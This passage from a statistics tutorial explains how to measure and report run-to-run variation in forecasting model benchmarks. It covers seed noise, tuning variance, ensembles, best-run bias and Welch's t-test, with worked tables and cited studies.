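Running a deterministic model again adds no information, so a table should label it as deterministic. For any model that ran only once, the standard deviation formula divides by n − 1 = 0, so *Hopformer* treats the result as undefined. Readers could mistake an entry of ±0.000 for evidence that the training was repeated and the results did not vary.

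### Which sources of variation were largest in 2021

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of variation one at a time on five tasks: classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source within training, they changed its seed 200 times and held everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement each time and tested on the examples left out.

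Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training data. On the classification tasks, most of the effect of resampling came from the limited size of the test set. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 independent test cases has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, even without retraining.

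Bouthillier and colleagues also ran each of three popular tuning methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, while holding the other random choices fixed. On average, the resulting settings caused about as much variation as the initial weights. The contributions of the different sources are not independent, so adding them up does not give the total.

None of the five tasks involved forecasting, and the networks are small and old by current standards, so the exact proportions are mainly of historical interest. But the reason retraining misses part of the variation still applies. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) splits the error of a test score into two parts. One part comes from which observations are in the test set, and every run on the same split shares it. The other comes from which of those observations a particular run gets wrong. Averaging several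 runs divides the second part by the number of runs but does not change the first.

Eve and colleagues recommend drawing many random splits. In their simulations, using 200 splits was as good as having a test set about five times larger for a simple regression and about ten times larger for a small neural network. Forecasters can't do this directly, because a random split would put observations from after the forecast origin into the training data. They can use several forecast origins instead, although neighbouring origins share much of the same data.

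### Why extra runs soon stop helping

Extra runs add little precision when they all share one set of tuned settings, as the formula for averages of correlated values shows. Suppose repeating the search for model A's settings would shift its relative error with a standard deviation of 0.0079, the same as retraining does. The table gives the true standard error of A's average under two procedures, along with the value s/√n would give if the researcher tuned only once.

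| Runs | Tuned once | Tuned again for every run | s/√n after tuning once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0050 | 0.0035 |
| 20 | 0.0081 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.0079 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 |

With a single tuning search, the standard error never falls below 0.0079, because every run uses the same lucky or unlucky settings. The usual estimate, s/√n, keeps shrinking as runs are added, because the spread between runs doesn't include the variation from tuning. After 100 runs, it understates the uncertainty by a factor of ten. The runs are still useful if the aim is only to measure how the model behaves under its present settings, and s/√n is correct for that purpose.

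Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. They compared against an ideal procedure in which every run gets new data, new random choices and a new search for settings. Even on the most favourable task, 100 runs that changed only the initial weights were about as precise as two ideal runs. Changing the data split each time gave the precision of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and changing everything except the tuned settings gave the precision of 2 to 100.

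Randomizing these other choices adds almost no computing time, because the researcher trains the model the same number of times either way. Repeating the search adds much more. For 100 runs, the ideal procedure took 1,070 hours of computing, compared with 21 hours with a single search. Bergsma and colleagues allowed each of their forecasting systems 100 tuning trials. With that many trials per search, five runs need 105 trainings if they share one search and 505 if each has its own.

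### Measurements on forecasting models

Recent forecasting studies have found that seed noise is small on average but uneven. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Häußer (2026) studied networks that are especially exposed to seed effects because their internal weights keep their random starting values and training fits only the output layer. Across 30 seeds with the best settings, the mean MASE ranged from 0.878 to 0.907 on 2,400 monthly series, but only from 1.078 to 1.089 on 1,200 quarterly series.

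The worst monthly result came almost entirely from one series. The largest error on any series was 60.4 with that seed and between 7 and 9 with the others. An error of 60.4 adds 0.025 to an average over 2,400 series. The run's median MASE was unremarkable, and with an error of 8 on that series it would have scored about 0.885, better than most of the other runs.

The best monthly result came from seed 42, which Häußer had also used to choose the settings on the same series. Someone who tuned and reported with seed 42 on these data would have published a score 0.011 better than the median of 0.889 over the 30 seeds. Häußer warns that this doesn't show the seed is better, and made the final comparison with other methods on a different sample of series.

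Noise also depends on the dataset and the horizon. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trained one network with five seeds and fixed settings. On the electricity dataset ETTh1, the standard deviation of the mean squared error was 0.001 at a horizon of 192 steps and 0.013, or 2.8% of the mean, at 720 steps. On a weather dataset, it was at most 0.001 at every horizon. *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) also used five seeds, and its model's standard deviation reached 0.010 on weather data and 6.5% of the mean on air-pollution data. Researchers therefore can't take the noise level from another paper's table, even for data with the same name.

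The amount of training data can also affect how much results vary between runs. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), a study of neural networks that predict whole distributions, ran each method 50 times at each of several training sizes. For some methods the variation peaked at particular sizes, and most single runs at those peaks gave a poor estimate of the average.

These results don't mean that published rankings are usually wrong. In the financial comparison with frozen settings, variation between seeds was negligible compared with the differences between models. The sensor-fault benchmark gives stronger evidence because it also repeated the search, and the same models led under all three seeds.

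### Similar accuracy, different forecasts

Two runs can have the same score but give a planner quite different forecasts. If 50 units sell, forecasts of 45.5 and 54.5 both have an absolute error of 4.5. In the four-region example, model A's five runs have mean absolute errors between 4.45 and 4.55 in the West, but on a single date when the observed value is 50, they might forecast 44, 48, 51, 55 and 57.

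Klee and Xia measured this kind of variation on two retail datasets. They forecast 3,049 products from M5 28 days ahead and 4,036 products from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, 16 days ahead. They trained each model ten times, changing only the seed. For every product and day, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten forecasts divided by their average. For the five forecasts in the West, it would be 5.2/51, or about 10%.

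The table shows the median of these values and the level that 10% of them exceed.

| Model | M5, median | M5, top 10% above | Favorita, median | Favorita, top 10% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 6.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| TFT | 4.1% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| PatchTST | 3.3% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| TiDE | 3.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| AutoGluon ensemble | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

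The first four rows are single neural networks. At a coefficient of variation of 19.2%, ten forecasts that average 100 units would typically span about 59 units from lowest to highest. DeepAR's coefficient of variation was at least this high on one in ten product-days in M5. Klee and Xia argue that planners are unlikely to accept changes of 20% that come only from retraining.

The result depends partly on how they prepared the forecasts, replacing negative values with zero and rounding everything to whole units. Rounding hides some small differences, which helps explain the medians of zero, but it can exaggerate others. For example, forecasts of 1.4 and 1.6 become 1 and 2.

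The AutoGluon ensemble combines 12 models, some of them deterministic, which explains much of its stability. It was also more accurate than the single models on M5. On Favorita, however, Chronos and the neural networks were more accurate, so a planner would have had to choose between more stable forecasts and more accurate ones. Klee and Xia tuned the single networks but left those inside the ensemble at their default settings, which may account for part of the difference.

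In *On Forecast Stability*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) call agreement between forecasts for the same date "replicability" when the forecasts share an origin and "vertical stability" when their origins differ. A company that retrains its model every month sees both kinds of change at once. Klee and Xia kept the data fixed to isolate the part of the change that comes from the model.

### Averaging scores and averaging forecasts

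After several runs, a researcher can score each run and average the scores, or average the forecasts and score the result. Averaging the scores estimates how well one typical run does. Scoring the averaged forecast measures an ensemble, a different forecasting method that needs all the runs for every forecast. The five forecasts for the West show the difference when the observed value is 50.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average of the scores | Score of the averaged forecast |
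|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 44 | 48 | 51 | 55 | 57 | | 51 |
| Absolute error | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Squared error | 36 | 4 | 1 | 25 | 49 | 23 | 1 |

The averaged forecast does better because errors in opposite directions cancel. More generally, a loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the separate losses. Absolute and squared errors are both convex. For squared error, the size of the gain follows from writing each run's error as (fᵣ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), where fᵣ is the forecast of run r, f̄ is the average forecast and y is the observation. When one squares this and averages over the runs, the cross terms cancel because the deviations from f̄ add up to zero:

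average of (fᵣ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵣ − f̄)²

In the example, this is 23 = 1 + 22. The gain equals the variance of the forecasts, so it is zero only if all runs give the same forecast. With absolute error, the gain is also zero when all the forecasts lie on the same side of the observation. If the observation had been 60, both methods would have given an absolute error of 9.

The guarantee also holds for root mean squared error, MASE and, if one averages the runs' quantiles, the weighted interval score. It can fail for other common measures. The symmetric percentage error divides the absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the observation. If the observation is 100, forecasts of 100 and 300 have errors of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but their average forecast of 200 has an error of 0.67. Averaging forecasts can also increase the geometric mean of errors over regions.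 If one run has errors of 1 and 9 in two regions and another has errors of 9 and 1, each run's geometric mean is 3. If all the errors have the same sign, the ensemble's error is 5 in both regions, so its geometric mean is 5.

Comparing one model's ensemble with a single run of another is unfair. Let v be the variance in a forecast due to retraining, and suppose the runs are independent. Averaging five runs reduces this variance to v/5, so a five-run ensemble has an expected squared error 0.8v lower than a single run of the same model. A reader could easily mistake this difference for a better architecture.

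To compare architectures, a researcher should either average the scores of single runs for both models or build ensembles of the same size for both. Reporting an ensemble is legitimate if the user would run one, but the table should include the computation it requires. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, trained each model five times to predict insurance claims, averaged the predictions before scoring, and counted the computation for all five runs. Averaging five runs into one ensemble gives a single score with no standard deviation. Measuring how much such an ensemble varies would take several ensembles, for example 25 runs in five groups of five.

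### Setting up the repeated runs

The researcher first fixes the regions, training period and test origins, and uses them for every model and run. If the split changes with the seed, all the models need the same splits, and the table should state that the standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between splits.

The next decision is whether to repeat the tuning for each run. If the budget allows only one search, it is still worth varying the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice in training. The table should then state that the standard deviation excludes variation from tuning. Each model should have the same number of tuning trials, as in Bergsma and colleagues' comparison.

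The researcher should write down the list of seeds before the first run and leave out the seed used for tuning. The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gap between the models. The researcher should also check that the code uses the listed seeds. The program for *AROpt* (2026), a training method for forecasting models, sets the seed to 2023 internally, and according to its instructions, users need to disable the lines that do this before making five repeated runs. Anyone who missed this step would get five nearly identical results and a standard deviation close to zero.

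The results should then include every run. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) lists reporting only the best of several runs as one of three practices that inflate published results for stock-market forecasts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 30 is 2.04 better. For model A, the best of 30 runs would look about 0.016 better than a typical run, which is a third of its gap to model B. If researchers save the forecasts as well as the scores, they can later build ensembles or compare the models date by date without retraining.

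Finally, the researcher needs a rule for runs that fail to converge, and should write it before seeing any test results, because the rule can change how models rank. When Eve and colleagues trained two language models to predict the star ratings of reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70–85% of comparisons based on a single split, but BERT had a slightly higher average score because a few of XLM-RoBERTa's runs failed badly. Dropping the failed runs would probably have given XLM-RoBERTa the higher average.

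A sound rule for restarting runs uses only training and validation data. For example, if a run's validation error is worse than the seasonal baseline's, the researcher restarts it with the next seed on the list, at most twice, and reports the number of restarts. The restarts are then part of the method, and anyone who uses the model later can follow the same rule. A run that does well on validation data but badly on test data stays in the average.

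Reporting the median beside the mean shows how much a few very poor runs affect the mean. Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, compared influenza forecasting models over ten seeds. Their model's median squared error was 0.416, 38% lower than the 0.668 of a network called iTransformer. The reduction in mean error was larger, at 55%, probably because a few very poor results raised iTransformer's mean.

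## What the standard deviation across runs tells a reader

In the four-region example, five training runs of model A give twenty relative errors, one for each region and run.

| Region | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.0079 |
| South | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.0079 |
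| East | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.0079 |
| West | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.0079 |
| Average | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.0079 |

The bottom row averages the four regions with equal weight. A results table would show 0.875 for model A, and the number after the ± sign depends on which part of this array the researcher summarizes.

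### Four numbers that can follow the ± sign

| Calculation | Model A | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over runs of the regional average | 0.0079 | How much the printed score changes with retraining |
| Average of each region's own standard deviation over runs | 0.0079 | How much a typical region's score changes with retraining |
| Standard deviation across regions | 0.05 | How much the regions differ from one another |
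| Standard error over runs | 0.0035 | How precisely five runs determine the average score |

The 0.05 comes from the four regional averages. They lie 0.075, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025 away from 0.875, so the squared distances add up to 0.0075. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives 0.05.

A table could print 0.875 ± 0.0035 or 0.875 ± 0.05 for the same forecasts, and both would be correct if the caption defined the number. Model B has the same four values around its own average of 0.825. Seeing ±0.05 beside both models, a reader might think they were indistinguishable, while ±0.0035 would make the gap look certain. But the 0.05 comes only from differences between each model's relative error in the North and elsewhere, and it would be just as large if training involved no randomness. The 0.0035 covers only the uncertainty from having five runs instead of many.

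According to the University of Edinburgh course note, it is not always clear whether a paper's error bars show the spread of results under different conditions or the uncertainty due to a limited test set. Some researchers print a 95% interval instead, which would be ±0.0098 for model A. A non-zero number beside a deterministic baseline can't be a standard deviation across runs.

### The average score and the single region

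The first two rows of that table agree only because each run shifts all four regions by the same amount. If the shifts were equally large but independent across regions, the second row would stay at 0.0079 and the first would fall to 0.0079/√4 = 0.0040.

The standard deviation of an average is never larger than the average of the separate standard deviations. A researcher comparing two models' average scores needs the standard deviation of the average, while an electricity company that serves only the West needs the standard deviation for the West.

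The standard deviation over seeds can be much larger for individual scores than for their average. *Earth World Model* (Qiao, Zhang and Liao, 2026) forecasts the output of four solar power sites at horizons of 4 hours, 12 hours and one day, using three seeds. It reports R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observations, so higher is better. Across the 12 combinations of site and horizon, the standard deviation over seeds ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0127 and averaged 0.0040. The three seeds' average scores over all 12 combinations spanned only 0.00049, so their standard deviation was below 0.0003.

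The overall average varied less than a tenth as much across runs as a typical combination did. If the 12 scores had varied independently, the average's standard deviation would have been about 0.0015, so the close agreement between runs is probably partly luck. A reader who saw only the overall figure would conclude that retraining hardly matters, although the 12-hour forecasts for one site had an R² of 0.8722 ± 0.0127.

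At the 4-hour horizon, the four sites had average R² values of 0.8980, 0.9095, 0.8806 and 0.9056, with a standard deviation of 0.0128 across sites. The average standard deviation over seeds at that horizon was 0.0013. These results could be reported as "0.898 ± 0.013" or "0.898 ± 0.001", depending on whether ± gives the standard deviation across sites or over seeds.

### Where the next retraining is likely to land

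The standard deviation across runs measures how far the result of one training run typically is from the average, given the same data and settings. This matters to a company that will train the model once and use the result. The Edinburgh note recommends it rather than a standard error for showing how reliable a method is across different fits.

If the scores follow a normal distribution and one knows the true standard deviation, about two thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two. With only a few runs, both the average and the standard deviation are uncertain, so the range for the next run has to be wider:

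average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here, s is the standard deviation over n runs, and t is the same multiplier as in a confidence interval, 2.78 for five runs. For model A, this gives 0.875 ± 0.024, so the next run should land between 0.851 and 0.899. The 95% interval for the average is narrower, from 0.865 to 0.885. With more runs, the interval for the average shrinks towards zero, but the range for the next run never gets narrower than about two true standard deviations on each side.

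The wider range also applies when checking whether a published result can be reproduced. Someone who trains model A once and gets 0.893 has no reason to suspect a mistake, even though 0.893 lies outside the confidence interval for the average. If the published score also comes from a single run, both scores vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0079 = 0.011.

### The same noise on different scales

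The size of the standard deviation relative to the score depends on the measure. For the site with an R² of 0.8722 ± 0.0127 over three runs, the standard deviation is 1.5% of the score. For the same runs, the mean squared error was 0.2962 ± 0.0296, a standard deviation of 10%. The R² looks steadier because most of it reflects variation that every run predicts well.

Model A's relative error of 0.875 ± 0.0079 can also be written as a skill of 0.125 ± 0.0079, where skill is one minus the relative error. The standard deviation is then 0.9% of the relative error but 6% of the skill. Both percentages are correct, but such percentages can be compared between two papers only if both papers use the same kind of score.

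Taking the square root of the mean squared error roughly halves its percentage spread across runs. If a run's mean squared error is higher than average by a small fraction δ, its root mean squared error is higher by about δ/2, since √(1 + δ) ≈ 1 + δ/2. For example, a mean squared error of 0.468 ± 0.013, a spread of 2.8%, becomes a root mean squared error of about 0.684 ± 0.0095, a spread of 1.4%.

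Mean squared error can vary much more than mean absolute error across the same runs. In *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, the HDMixer model had a mean squared error of 0.313 ± 0.011 and a mean absolute error of 0.336 ± 0.001 on solar power data over three seeds. A few large misses in one run could produce this pattern, since squaring gives them extra weight.

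### What all the runs have in common

The standard deviation across runs doesn't include variation from anything the runs share, such as the tuned settings, the regions and the test period. The runs may also share part of the training. For each horizon, Qiao and colleagues started all three solar runs from the same pretrained model, so their standard deviations leave out any variation from pretraining.

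Suppose that model A's relative error also varied from one test year to the next with a standard deviation of 0.02, independently of the training run. The relative error of a newly trained model A in a new year would then have a standard deviation of √(0.0079² + 0.02²) = 0.0215. A table that reported only the run-to-run ±0.0079 would leave out most of this uncertainty.

Repeated runs don't enlarge the test set. At one solar site, Qiao and colleagues had 361 test windows at the 4-hour horizon, and the model forecast the same 361 with each seed. They advise against multiplying these counts by the number of seeds. Three runs give 1,083 forecasts to score, but all three cover the same weather.

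A fault that shifts every run's score by the same amount doesn't change the standard deviation, because the distances between the scores stay the same. If model A's training data included part of the test period and this lowered its relative error by 0.03 in every run, the average would fall from 0.875 to 0.845, but the standard deviation would still be 0.0079.

Qiao and colleagues also compared five versions of a wind-power model, using forecasts four hours ahead at a site called Kelmarsh. Version v11 varied least across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0013 in R². It was also the only version that failed a test in which changing the wind forecast for later hours should leave the power forecasts for earlier hours unchanged. This failure makes v11 unsuitable for predicting what would happen if the wind changed, which was one of its intended uses, though it doesn't make v11's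 ordinary forecasts inaccurate. Repeating the training more times would not have revealed the problem.

### Noise across runs and noise across recordings

Run-to-run noise can be tiny even when the limited test data leave much more uncertainty. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares models that forecast how often individual neurons in a mouse's brain will fire in the next 50 milliseconds. Its main comparison uses 27,212 neurons from 39 recording sessions, and the sessions play the role of regions. The main score is the correlation between forecast and observed activity, averaged over neurons with more weight on those whose activity varies more.

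They trained their three best models with more than one seed, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.0003. For the leading models, the correlation between the forecast and actual activity of the whole recorded population had a standard error of about 0.015 across the 39 sessions. This is about 50 times the largest standard deviation across seeds, but the comparison is rough because the two figures refer to different scores. A standard error of 0.015 over 39 sessions implies that the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.015 × √39 = 0.094 across sessions.

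On the main score, the Mamba model averaged 0.4998 and the LRU model scored 0.480. Minnick and colleagues describe this gap as more than 60 standard deviations of seed noise. But they trained LRU only once, so the figure assumes that LRU is about as stable as the models they retrained. That is plausible, and with a gap this large, LRU would have to be far noisier than those models for retraining to reverse the order.

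The differences between recordings are harder to dismiss. Mamba had an average population correlation of 0.748 and the model HGRN2 had 0.733, a gap of one standard error. Minnick and colleagues therefore treat their five leading models as a group and regard the order within it as suggestive. This may be too cautious, because they use each model's separate standard error even though all the models forecast the same sessions. But the 39 sessions come from only ten mice, and if recordings from the same mouse resemble one another, the standard errors are too small.

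### How the noise changes with the horizon

A single ± value for a model can also hide differences between horizons, as a five-seed experiment with the network EntroPE shows. EntroPE divides a series into entropy-guided patches, with boundaries at points where the next value is hard to predict. Four of the five datasets in the experiment, the ETT datasets, record the load and temperature of electricity transformers, hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1 and ETTm2. The table gives the standard deviation of the mean squared error, with its size relative to the average error in brackets.

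| Dataset | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.004 (1.0%) | 0.001 (0.2%) | 0.004 (0.9%) | 0.013 (2.8%) |
| ETTh2 | 0.005 (1.5%) | 0.007 (1.7%) | 0.004 (1.0%) | 0.012 (2.7%) |
| ETTm1 | 0.006 (1.7%) | 0.003 (0.8%) | 0.007 (1.7%) | 0.006 (1.3%) |
| ETTm2 | 0.003 (1.6%) | 0.005 (1.9%) | 0.007 (2.1%) | 0.010 (2.3%) |
| Weather | 0.001 (0.6%) | 0.000 | 0.001 (0.4%) | 0.001 (0.3%) |

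On three of the five datasets, the standard deviation was largest at the longest horizon. It rose with every increase in horizon only on ETTm2. Most of that rise came from the error, which more than doubled between 96 and 720 steps. As a percentage of the error, the standard deviation grew only from 1.6% to 2.3%. On ETTm1 and the weather data, the standard deviation did not grow with the horizon.

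Averaging over the four horizons before computing the standard deviation makes the noise look smaller. On ETTh1, the four standard deviations average 0.0055. If the runs at different horizons vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is √(0.004² + 0.001² + 0.004² + 0.013²)/4 = 0.0036. A separate experiment with three seeds, which averaged over the horizons first, gave 0.004 for ETTh1. Its settings were different, so the agreement is only approximate, but we would expect it if each horizon has its own training run. A user who needs only the 720-step forecast should expect a standard deviation more than three times the averaged one.

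### How well a few runs measure the noise

A standard deviation s computed from three or five runs is a rough estimate. If the n scores are independent and normally distributed with a true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of that distribution give a 95% interval for σ. The table gives the ends of this interval as multiples of the reported s.

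| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit | Shrinkage if one divides by n instead of n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 2% |

Given model A's five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie between 0.0047 and 0.023. Even the upper limit is less than half the 0.05 gap between the models. With three runs and the same reported standard deviation of 0.0079, the upper limit would be 0.050, as large as the gap.

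The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, and small samples tend to underestimate the standard deviation. With three runs, the reported standard deviation is below the true one 63% of the time, even when the researcher divides by n − 1. Three scores that happen to be nearly equal can therefore make a noisy method look stable.

Dividing by n makes the underestimate worse. For model A, it would give 0.0071 instead of 0.0079. The same five scores can have different standard deviations depending on the software. According to the Edinburgh note, the Python library NumPy divides by n unless the user sets ddof=1, while Matlab divides by n − 1 by default.

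When a table contains many standard deviations, each from a few runs, some will look very different by chance. Among Qiao and colleagues' 12 combinations of solar site and horizon, the largest standard deviation was 21 times the smallest. If all 12 had the same true noise and varied independently, with three runs each, the largest would typically be about seven times the smallest, and a ratio of 21 or more would occur about 8% of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence that some sites and horizons are noisier than others.

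If the noise is similar in all 12 combinations, averaging their variances gives a much better estimate. The square root of the average variance is 0.0052, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073 based on 12 sets of three independent runs. Averaging doesn't work in the four-region example because all four regions reflect the same five shifts.

With so few runs, the individual scores are more informative than their standard deviation. Qiao and colleagues report every score for the wind-power model.

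| Version | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average R² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v11 | 0.8071 | 0.8078 | 0.8096 | 0.8081 | 0.0013 |
| m2sc | 0.8144 | 0.8154 | 0.8177 | 0.8158 | 0.0017 |
| v4e | 0.7392 | 0.6776 | 0.7320 | 0.7163 | 0.0336 |
| v4h | 0.7392 | 0.7188 | 0.7461 | 0.7347 | 0.0142 |
| v4n | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.758 | 0.785 | 0.024 |

Versions v4e and v4h come from the same training runs of the same network and differ only in the rule for choosing which saved copy to keep. Qiao and colleagues report that the rule in v4h reduced the standard deviation by 57.7%. Most of the reduction comes from seed 1, where the score rose from 0.6776 to 0.7188. If two methods with equal noise each had three independent runs, their standard deviations would differ by this much about 30% of the time. The evidence here is somewhat stronger because both rules were applied to the same training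 runs, but three seeds are too few to measure the reduction.

The difference between v11 and v4e is more convincing. The standard deviation of v4e is 26 times that of v11, and if all five versions were equally noisy, a ratio that large between the highest and lowest would occur less than 2% of the time. Noise can therefore vary greatly between designs tested on the same data, so one model's standard deviation is a poor guide to another's.

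### Rounding

A standard deviation printed as 0.000 usually means the value was too small to show at three decimals. The EntroPE paper states that its zeros are values below 0.0005.

Rounding also affects nonzero values. On ETTm2, that paper lists a mean squared error of 0.283 ± 0.001 for TimeMosaic and 0.285 ± 0.001 for EntroPE. Before rounding, the gap could have been anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003, and each standard deviation from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so the gap could be as small as 0.7 standard deviations or as large as 6.

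Minnick and colleagues' table of seeds gives the scores for the original seed to three decimals and most of the others to four. Mamba's three scores are 0.500, 0.4994 and 0.4999. Since 0.500 could stand for anything between 0.4995 and 0.5005, a reader who recomputes the standard deviation could get any value from about 0.0003 to 0.0006. This uncertainty hardly matters for the 0.020 gap between Mamba and LRU, but it does matter for the 0.0012 gap between HGRN2 and the Transformer. The Transformer also has only two runs because the third failed on a faulty computer. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could be as much as 32 times the reported 0.0003.

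### Reporting the best run

Reporting only the best run overstates a model's typical accuracy. If two runs have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average gap between them is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The better run's error is half that gap below the average of the two, so its expected error is 0.56σ below the true average. This expected advantage grows with the number of runs.

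| Number of runs | Best run's advantage, in standard deviations | Reduction in model A's relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.0045 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0092 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0122 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.0161 |

The average score across runs becomes more stable as more runs are added, but the best score keeps improving. If researchers report their best run, two of them could publish different scores for the same model only because one had more computing time.

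Reporting the best run also favours noisy models. Suppose two models have an average relative error of 0.850, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.015. The best of five runs would be about 0.8465 for the steady model and 0.833 for the noisy one. The noisy model would look better by 0.014, although a user who trained either model once would expect the same error.

The wind-power scores show this effect in real data. Version m2sc had an average R² of 0.816 and v4n had 0.785, a gap of 0.031. The gap between their best runs, which scored 0.818 and 0.803, was only about half as large because v4n varied much more between seeds.

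The bias can be larger if the researcher picks the best run separately for each row of a table. For EntroPE on ETTh1, choosing the best of five seeds at each of the four horizons would lower the average error by about 1.16 × 0.0055 = 0.0064. Choosing the one seed with the best average over the horizons would lower it by about 1.16 × 0.0036 = 0.0042. The two methods give the same result in the four-region example because the same run is best in every region.

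An earlier comparison in the EntroPE paper used EntroPE's best seed and took the older rival models' scores from another publication. The paper's main comparison now uses averages over three seeds. The table shows EntroPE's mean squared error under each reporting method, averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | Best seed, earlier comparison | Three seeds, main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.427 ± 0.004 |
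| ETTh2 | 0.366 | 0.369 ± 0.005 |
| ETTm1 | 0.378 | 0.379 ± 0.003 |
| ETTm2 | 0.286 | 0.285 ± 0.001 |

On ETTh1, the best-seed result was 0.010 lower than the later average. That is 2.5 standard deviations, more than the choice of seed would normally explain. At 336 steps alone, the error was 0.429 in the earlier comparison and 0.459 in the main one, while the standard deviation at that horizon in the five-seed experiment was 0.004. On ETTm2, the best seed was slightly worse than the later average. Other changes between the two experiments must therefore have mattered too, so a reader can't reliably correct a best-run score by adding 1.16 standard deviations to it.

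Choosing a run by its error on validation data is legitimate because the test data play no part in the choice. The method is then to train several models and keep one, which a user can also do. The gain in accuracy depends on how well validation errors predict test errors. If their correlation across runs is 0.5, keeping the best of five lowers the expected test error by half of 1.16 standard deviations, or about 0.0046 for model A. The table should then state that each score required five training runs.

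## Testing a gap between two models against run-to-run noise

A gap of one standard deviation between two models is much better evidence of a real difference after ten runs than after three. Readers often trust a gap if the error bars don't overlap, if it exceeds one standard deviation, or if it exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. These rules of thumb can mislead because they ignore the number of runs.

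### Rules of thumb

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two models had the same true average. Researchers usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. The table gives p for gaps that just satisfy each rule when the two models have equal standard deviations. The values come from Welch's t-test, which the next subsection explains.

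| Rule, only just satisfied | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap equals one standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Gap equals the sum of both standard deviations | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |
| Bars of ±1 standard error touch | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bars showing 95% intervals touch | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Two batches of three runs of the same model would differ by one standard deviation or more 29% of the time, so a threshold of one standard deviation is far too lenient for the three to five runs that most papers report. Requiring the gap to exceed the sum of the two models' standard deviations is the same as requiring that their ±1 standard deviation bars don't overlap. This is safer, but still too lenient with three runs.

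For independent runs, the difference between two scores with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B has a standard deviation of √(σ_A² + σ_B²). An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues instead gives σ_A + σ_B for unpaired scores, which is too large. When σ_A and σ_B are equal, the correct value is about 30% smaller.

How to interpret an overlap between error bars depends on what they show. Bars of ±1 standard error can separate when p is about 0.2, however many runs there are. With 95% intervals, the bars can overlap even when p is well below 0.05. Suppose another model had an average relative error of 0.857 and the same spread as model A over five runs. Its interval, 0.847 to 0.867, would overlap model A's, 0.865 to 0.885, yet p would be 0.007.

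### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of that gap:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is a model's average over runs, s its standard deviation across runs and n its number of runs. Each run contributes one score, already averaged over regions, origins and horizons. For models A and B in the four-region example, the calculation goes as follows:

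1. Square the standard deviation of 0.0079 and divide by 5. This gives 0.0000125 for each model.
2. Add the two values and take the square root. The standard error of the gap is 0.005.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: t = 0.05/0.005 = 10.
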